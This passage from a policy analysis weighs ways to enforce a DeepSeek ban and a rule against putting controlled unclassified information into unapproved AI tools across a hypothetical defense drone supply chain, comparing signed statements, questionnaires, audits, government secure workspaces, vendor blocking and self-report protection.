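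Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis* reports that among public servants who were enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with little support for AI, 64 percent used personal log-ins at work and 70 percent used AI without their manager knowing. Kiteworks concludes that employees who lack approved tools find their own. Supporting that conclusion would require showing lower rates among similarly enthusiastic staff with good support, after allowing for other differences between the two kinds of workplace.

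Employees may not use the tools they are given. Only 35 percent of GSA employees tried the agency's own chatbot in its first five weeks, according to GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools*. The rest may have had no use for a chatbot, and the figure does not show how many of them were using a public one instead.

In the Melbourne study, 70 percent of AI users used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer. Those shares add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent used both. For these users, the employer's tool had not replaced the public one, although some may have used each for different work and with permission.

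An approved chatbot would help the machine shop only if it were at least as convenient as the phone in the machinist's pocket. If the vendor falls short of the FedRAMP rule and the chatbot may not receive CUI, the machinist still has no permitted way to ask about the note on the drawing. With a compliant tool on a shared computer across the shop floor, the machinist could ask, but it would take longer than ten seconds. No study appears to have compared unapproved use at the same companies before and after they introduced an approved tool, and an owner would need that evidence to decide whether the license is worth buying.

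## Which ways of enforcing an AI restriction could work at the lower tiers?

No detection tool the machine shop could buy would show what a machinist types into a phone on a mobile network. A buyer or the Pentagon could still try to enforce an AI rule with signed statements, questionnaires, spot checks or outside audits. Alternatively, the Pentagon could give suppliers a secure workspace, AI vendors could refuse some uses, or the government could protect companies that report their own breaches.

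### A product and an event

A ban on DeepSeek is mainly about which product a company has. A product usually leaves evidence, such as an installed program, an account or a line in a web log, and that evidence is often still there a month later. The main difficulty is recognizing the product inside other software.

The rule against putting CUI into unapproved tools restricts what employees do with data. A machinist may ask a free chatbot a general question about coatings, but breaks the rule by adding the bore diameter from a CUI drawing. A list of the shop's software would be the same in both cases, so checking compliance requires a record of what the machinist entered or someone who will admit to it.

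Suppose that every purchase order in the drone chain contains both rules, and that each company breaks each rule once.

| Company | Breach of the DeepSeek ban | Breach of the CUI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | An engineer opens DeepSeek's website on a company laptop to draft a test report | An engineer uploads a marked drawing to a consumer chatbot from a company laptop |
| Actuator maker | Programmers run a downloaded DeepSeek model on the company's server | A transcription bot records a video call about the drawing |
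| Machine shop | The program that prices the drone order has a DeepSeek model inside it, and nobody at the shop knows | The machinist types the coating note into a phone |
| IT provider | A technician uses DeepSeek through a reseller to repair the shop's server | A technician connects an unapproved AI search tool to the shop's files |

### Statements and questionnaires

A signed statement is the easiest option. The actuator maker adds a line to its purchase order and the shop's owner signs it, which takes a few minutes. The signature doesn't prove that the shop complies. In the GSA audit of banned telecommunications equipment, all 23 sellers with confirmed violations had certified that they had none. Still, a statement can make the owner ask the staff before signing, and if the form includes a warning, it is harder to claim ignorance later.

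A company could also attach evidence. PreVeil, which sells compliance products to contractors, has proposed to the Pentagon that small companies do "evidence-based, auditable" self-assessments, with real consequences for false answers, while larger ones continue to use outside assessors. For an AI rule, the evidence might be a software inventory and a month of web-filter reports. These would probably expose the actuator maker's DeepSeek server, but they would show nothing about the phone.

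A buyer can go further with a questionnaire on which AI tools a supplier uses, whose models they run on and who records its meetings. The machine shop's owner would not know about the model in the shop's pricing program until a question like this prompted a letter to the software maker. Buyers already have to confirm a subcontractor's CMMC status before awarding some work, so they are used to asking.

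Each company has to spend time answering the questions, and the prime has to spend time reading the answers. The questions also have to go down the chain by the same route as the clauses. Ten customers with ten different forms could take up a working week of the shop's time every year. *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a collection of member comments from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, includes a similar complaint from a company that has to describe the same safeguard in its security plan, policies, workbooks and logs. A standard form that every buyer accepted would address most of this objection.

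### Spot checks and audits

The Pentagon once considered spot checks of lower-tier suppliers, according to PubK. The assessment clause already gives Pentagon staff access to subcontractors' facilities and systems, but only to check compliance with NIST SP 800-171, so a search for DeepSeek would need a new clause.

In GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*, former Pentagon deputy chief information officer Leslie Beavers suggested a cheaper check. Companies would sign a self-assessment, and the government would scan the systems they expose to the internet. She thought this could provide 80 or 90 percent of the assurance needed. Her estimate may be right for unpatched servers, but an outside scan would probably find none of the eight breaches in the table, since they all happen inside a company's network or on someone else's service.

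Random visits are more promising. If assessors visited 800 companies a year out of the roughly 80,000 that hold CUI, each company's annual chance of a visit would be 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 16,000 for a False Claims Act settlement. Even 400 random visits would be enough to estimate the share of companies breaking a rule to within about five percentage points, which is impossible with existing data. But the Pentagon would have to draw the sample from its score database, so it would miss any shop that never filed a score and whose buyer forgot the clause.

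The odds of a visit alone would not make compliance worth the money. Suppose the shop spends $5,000 a year on licenses and training to obey the CUI rule, and a visit uncovers half of all breaches. The penalty would have to exceed $1 million for compliance to pay, which is 20 years of profit for the hypothetical shop that earns $50,000 a year from defense work. But companies do not seem to reason this way, since many corrected inflated scores in 2022 when they learned that reviews were coming.

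The Pentagon would pay for the visits. Jacob Hill of the compliance firm Summit 7 told GovCIO Media that the Pentagon's own team has a limited number of auditors. Shorter remote checks on a few AI questions would let those auditors cover more companies but would find less.

Contractors pay for third-party audits. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, put the average cost of Level 2 compliance at roughly $150,000. A small manufacturer told the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement that the assessment was its largest cost with the least direct return, because a company has already made its security improvements before the assessor arrives. That is fair, but many companies make those improvements because they will be audited. Hill defended the audits by pointing to contractors' inflated self-scores.

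An auditor told to look for AI would find the search tool connected to the shop's files, because the connection is a setting that stays in place. But the auditor could miss an AI feature that arrived in an update a week after the visit, because the next visit would be three years away. Assessors are also in short supply, so it would be hard to add to their work.

### A secure workspace from the government

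The Pentagon could also give the machine shop a place to keep the drawing. The Army does this for some small companies through its Next-Generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE) program, which pays approved providers to set up cloud workspaces already configured to meet much of NIST SP 800-171. The Army planned to set aside about $26 million in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces effort to help small business meet cybersecurity requirements*. *Summit 7 selected for Army pilot program* (256 Today) reports that the resulting contract lets eight companies compete for up to $49 million of work through May 2031.

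Exostar's *The NCODE Pilot*, a paper for small businesses working on the Golden Dome missile-defense program, names two active providers, ATX Defense and Exostar itself. Participation is voluntary and has no initial cost. Each company and its provider agree in writing how to divide the security duties, so the company must still meet some of the 110 requirements.

Summit 7's *What is NCODE?* describes more of the program's terms, though Summit 7 is one of the eight providers and wants customers. It says the pilot, due to start in May 2026, could take up to 1,000 companies and save each about $100,000, though participants would still pay for any outside assessment. It also says the program serves contractors with two to ten employees, so the 40-person machine shop would be too large. Exostar's paper gives no size limit and says only that the Army identifies the participants.

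Nobody appears to have published how many companies have joined. The only definite count is for Valion Cloud, the Pentagon's other pilot, which has 75 participants. *Pentagon small business office plans pilot with companies* (Friedman, 2023) described an earlier plan for 25 to 50 companies, so these efforts have started small.

If the whole $49 million went to 1,000 companies over five years, each would get $9,800 a year. Spending the same on each of the 76,600 companies that the Pentagon expected to need an outside Level 2 assessment would cost about $750 million a year, and probably more, since most of them have more than ten employees. Companies already pay much of that cost themselves, each separately.

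A workspace would change the drone chain more than any of the checks. The actuator maker could share a link to the drawing, which the shop's staff would open in the workspace. The IT provider's server would never hold the drawing, so a technician could not expose it to an AI search tool. The workspace would protect the drawing less on the shop floor, where a machinist needs it next to the milling machine and could read a note off a screen or printout as easily as before. Exostar says workspaces for manufacturing will come later.

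A workspace with an approved AI assistant could solve part of that problem by giving the machinist a lawful way to ask about the coating. It is unclear whether NCODE includes one. Exostar's paper lists office software such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and the Army's notice for its *Industry Event- Next-generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE)* lists software-development and engineering tools for later versions, but neither mentions an AI assistant. The Pentagon has chatbots for its own workforce on GenAI.mil, a site it launched in December 2025, but users need a Pentagon identity card. A contractor who works in a Pentagon office may have one, but a machinist in a private shop usually does not.

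A shop that wants to buy its own approved assistant faces changing requirements because FedRAMP is revising its categories. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told the Pentagon that industry fears the department will not accept the new "Class C" certification as equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. In that case, an AI service could hold a current federal certification and the shop still could not use it on the drawing.

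Some companies object to separate workspaces altogether. One of the Coalition's members keeps a commercial system and a CUI system with different email addresses, but government purchasing systems generally list one business contact, so a controlled file can arrive in the wrong inbox without warning. Sending links instead of attachments would prevent some of these accidents, but not those where a buyer attaches the file out of habit.

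The Pentagon has already accepted the idea of providing secure facilities for classified work itself. In September 2026 the Department of War (2026) announced about 50 mobile secure facilities for suppliers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them.

### Refusal by the AI vendor

AI vendors already block some users. OpenAI began blocking its developer service in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners from countries it does not serve, including China. A vendor can check where a connection comes from and, with more effort, who owns a business customer, but it cannot easily tell that someone with a free account and a personal email address makes drone parts.

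AI vendors could match business customers against the government's list of registered contractors, but refusing to serve the matches would be a mistake. Most of what a machine shop asks a chatbot is legal, and many lower-tier suppliers may not be on the list.

It would be better for the vendor to check the content. A chatbot could easily recognize a drawing with a CUI banner, stop the upload and warn the user. This would probably catch the prime's engineer at almost no cost. It would not catch the machinist, whose retyped note looks like any other machining question. Suppose that one machining question in 1,000 contains CUI, and that a filter catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. In a million questions, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 11 of every 12 refusals would be for questions that contain no CUI.

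Vendors also have reasons not to check prompts for CUI. Customers dislike having their prompts inspected, and a vendor that identifies a prompt as CUI then knows that it holds information it has no authority to keep. A check that runs on the user's own device and warns the user before the upload avoids the second problem.

Blocking works worse for the DeepSeek ban. DeepSeek has no evident reason to enforce an American ban on itself, and the actuator maker runs a downloaded copy that no vendor can block. American cloud companies and software makers that offer DeepSeek models could switch them off for customers who say they do defense work. That might work for the shop's pricing program if the shop knew to ask.

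Employers can also do some blocking, because several AI vendors let a business limit its network to company accounts. This would stop the prime's engineer from using a personal account on the office network, but not on a phone using mobile data. One contractor in the Coalition's comments also lists blocking unapproved tools among the controls that cause severe operational friction.

### Protection for companies that report themselves

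The machinist's question to an AI tool on the phone may leave no record that the shop can see, so someone has to volunteer the information. The risks of doing so currently outweigh the benefits. Prompt disclosure can reduce the shop's legal exposure, but the actuator maker will learn that there was an incident and can take its next order elsewhere.

In *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, Cummings (2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the Pentagon for a safe harbor for organizations that "followed published guidance and documented reasonable due diligence." EDUCAUSE expects self-assessment backed by the False Claims Act to expose even careful universities to lawsuits. A safe harbor would help a shop that had trained its staff and provided an approved tool before the machinist made a mistake, but it would not give a shop that had done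 neither a reason to come forward.

American aviation rewards people for disclosing safety mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine a pilot, or suspend the pilot's certificate, for an accidental violation that the pilot reported within ten days. Crimes, accidents and repeat violations do not qualify. The scheme protects the person who knows what happened, and a version for AI restrictions would need to do the same. If it protected only the shop, a machinist could still lose their job for speaking up.

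NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The Pentagon could not fully copy this, because to judge the damage it has to know which drawing leaked. It could still promise not to use a promptly filed report of a first-time, accidental leak against the shop or the employee, and it could stop requiring the shop to tell its customer about these small incidents.

Critics would say that protecting companies that report violations excuses carelessness, and that companies would report a trivial chatbot question to shield themselves from a case about years of bad security. To prevent this, the protection could cover only the reported event and leave false scores and long-running failures open to prosecution. The government would give up little money, since it seems very unlikely to sue over a single pasted note, and it would gain information it almost never gets now.

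### The drone chain under each design

In the tables, "likely" means the design would normally prevent or reveal the breach if the company took part or an assessor visited. "Possible" means it would do so only with good records, a careful answer or a willing witness. The tables assume that the Pentagon has told assessors to check both rules. The entries are judgments, since nobody has tested these designs against one another.

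For the DeepSeek ban:

| Design | Prime: website | Actuator maker: downloaded model | Machine shop: model in pricing program | IT provider: reseller account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Prime's questionnaire | Not asked | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Government spot check | Likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Third-party audit | Likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
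| Secure workspace | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Vendor blocking | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Self-report protection | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |

For the CUI rule:

| Design | Prime: uploaded drawing | Actuator maker: transcription bot | Machine shop: note typed into phone | IT provider: AI search tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
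| Prime's questionnaire | Not asked | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Government spot check | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| Third-party audit | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| Secure workspace | Possible | Possible | Possible, with an approved assistant | Likely |
| Vendor blocking | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Self-report protection | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

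The machinist's question to an AI on a phone is the hardest case. An approved assistant might make the question unnecessary, and protecting workers who admit to such use might bring it to light afterward, but neither is certain. The DeepSeek model in the pricing program is also hard to catch, because nobody at the shop would know to report it. The shop or an assessor could find out only by asking the software maker.

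A prime that cares mostly about DeepSeek would therefore get the most for its money from a short questionnaire and occasional checks of the answers. If it cares mostly about CUI, it would do better to spend the same money on keeping the drawing off the shop's own systems.

### Binding fewer companies

Each of these designs would cost less if the rule covered fewer companies. The Pentagon estimated that 64 percent of CMMC requirements would call only for Level 1, according to Fenwick's *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*. But the law firm expected program offices to use the CUI marking so often that many contractors would need Level 2 anyway. One Coalition member received acquisition material marked CUI that seemed to contain only public information about companies. EDUCAUSE wants the Pentagon to keep CUI requirements out of contracts and subcontracts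 that are not expected to involve CUI.

Narrowing the rule would make spot checks much more effective. If the strictest AI rule covered only the 8,000 companies with the most sensitive drawings, the same 800 visits would reach one company in ten each year. Under the earlier assumptions, the penalty needed to make compliance worthwhile would fall from $1 million to $100,000. That is two years of the shop's defense profit, and losing a customer could cost the shop that much.

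A foreign intelligence service could still learn something from companies that a narrow rule leaves out, especially by combining many harmless-looking drawings. Someone also has to decide which drawings are sensitive, and officials sometimes get this wrong. For example, another member of the Coalition saw a solicitation that required CMMC Level 3, but the requirement was dropped after a review. These problems exist under a broad rule too, and a machinist who sees the CUI marking on everything learns to ignore it.

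A narrower ban on DeepSeek might be harder to enforce. A downloaded model doesn't have to send anything to China, so Congress could limit the ban to services that pass data to DeepSeek and to software that goes into a weapon. The actuator maker could then keep its local model for office work. But finding the model would no longer be enough to establish a breach, and an assessor would have to ask what the programmers had used it to write.
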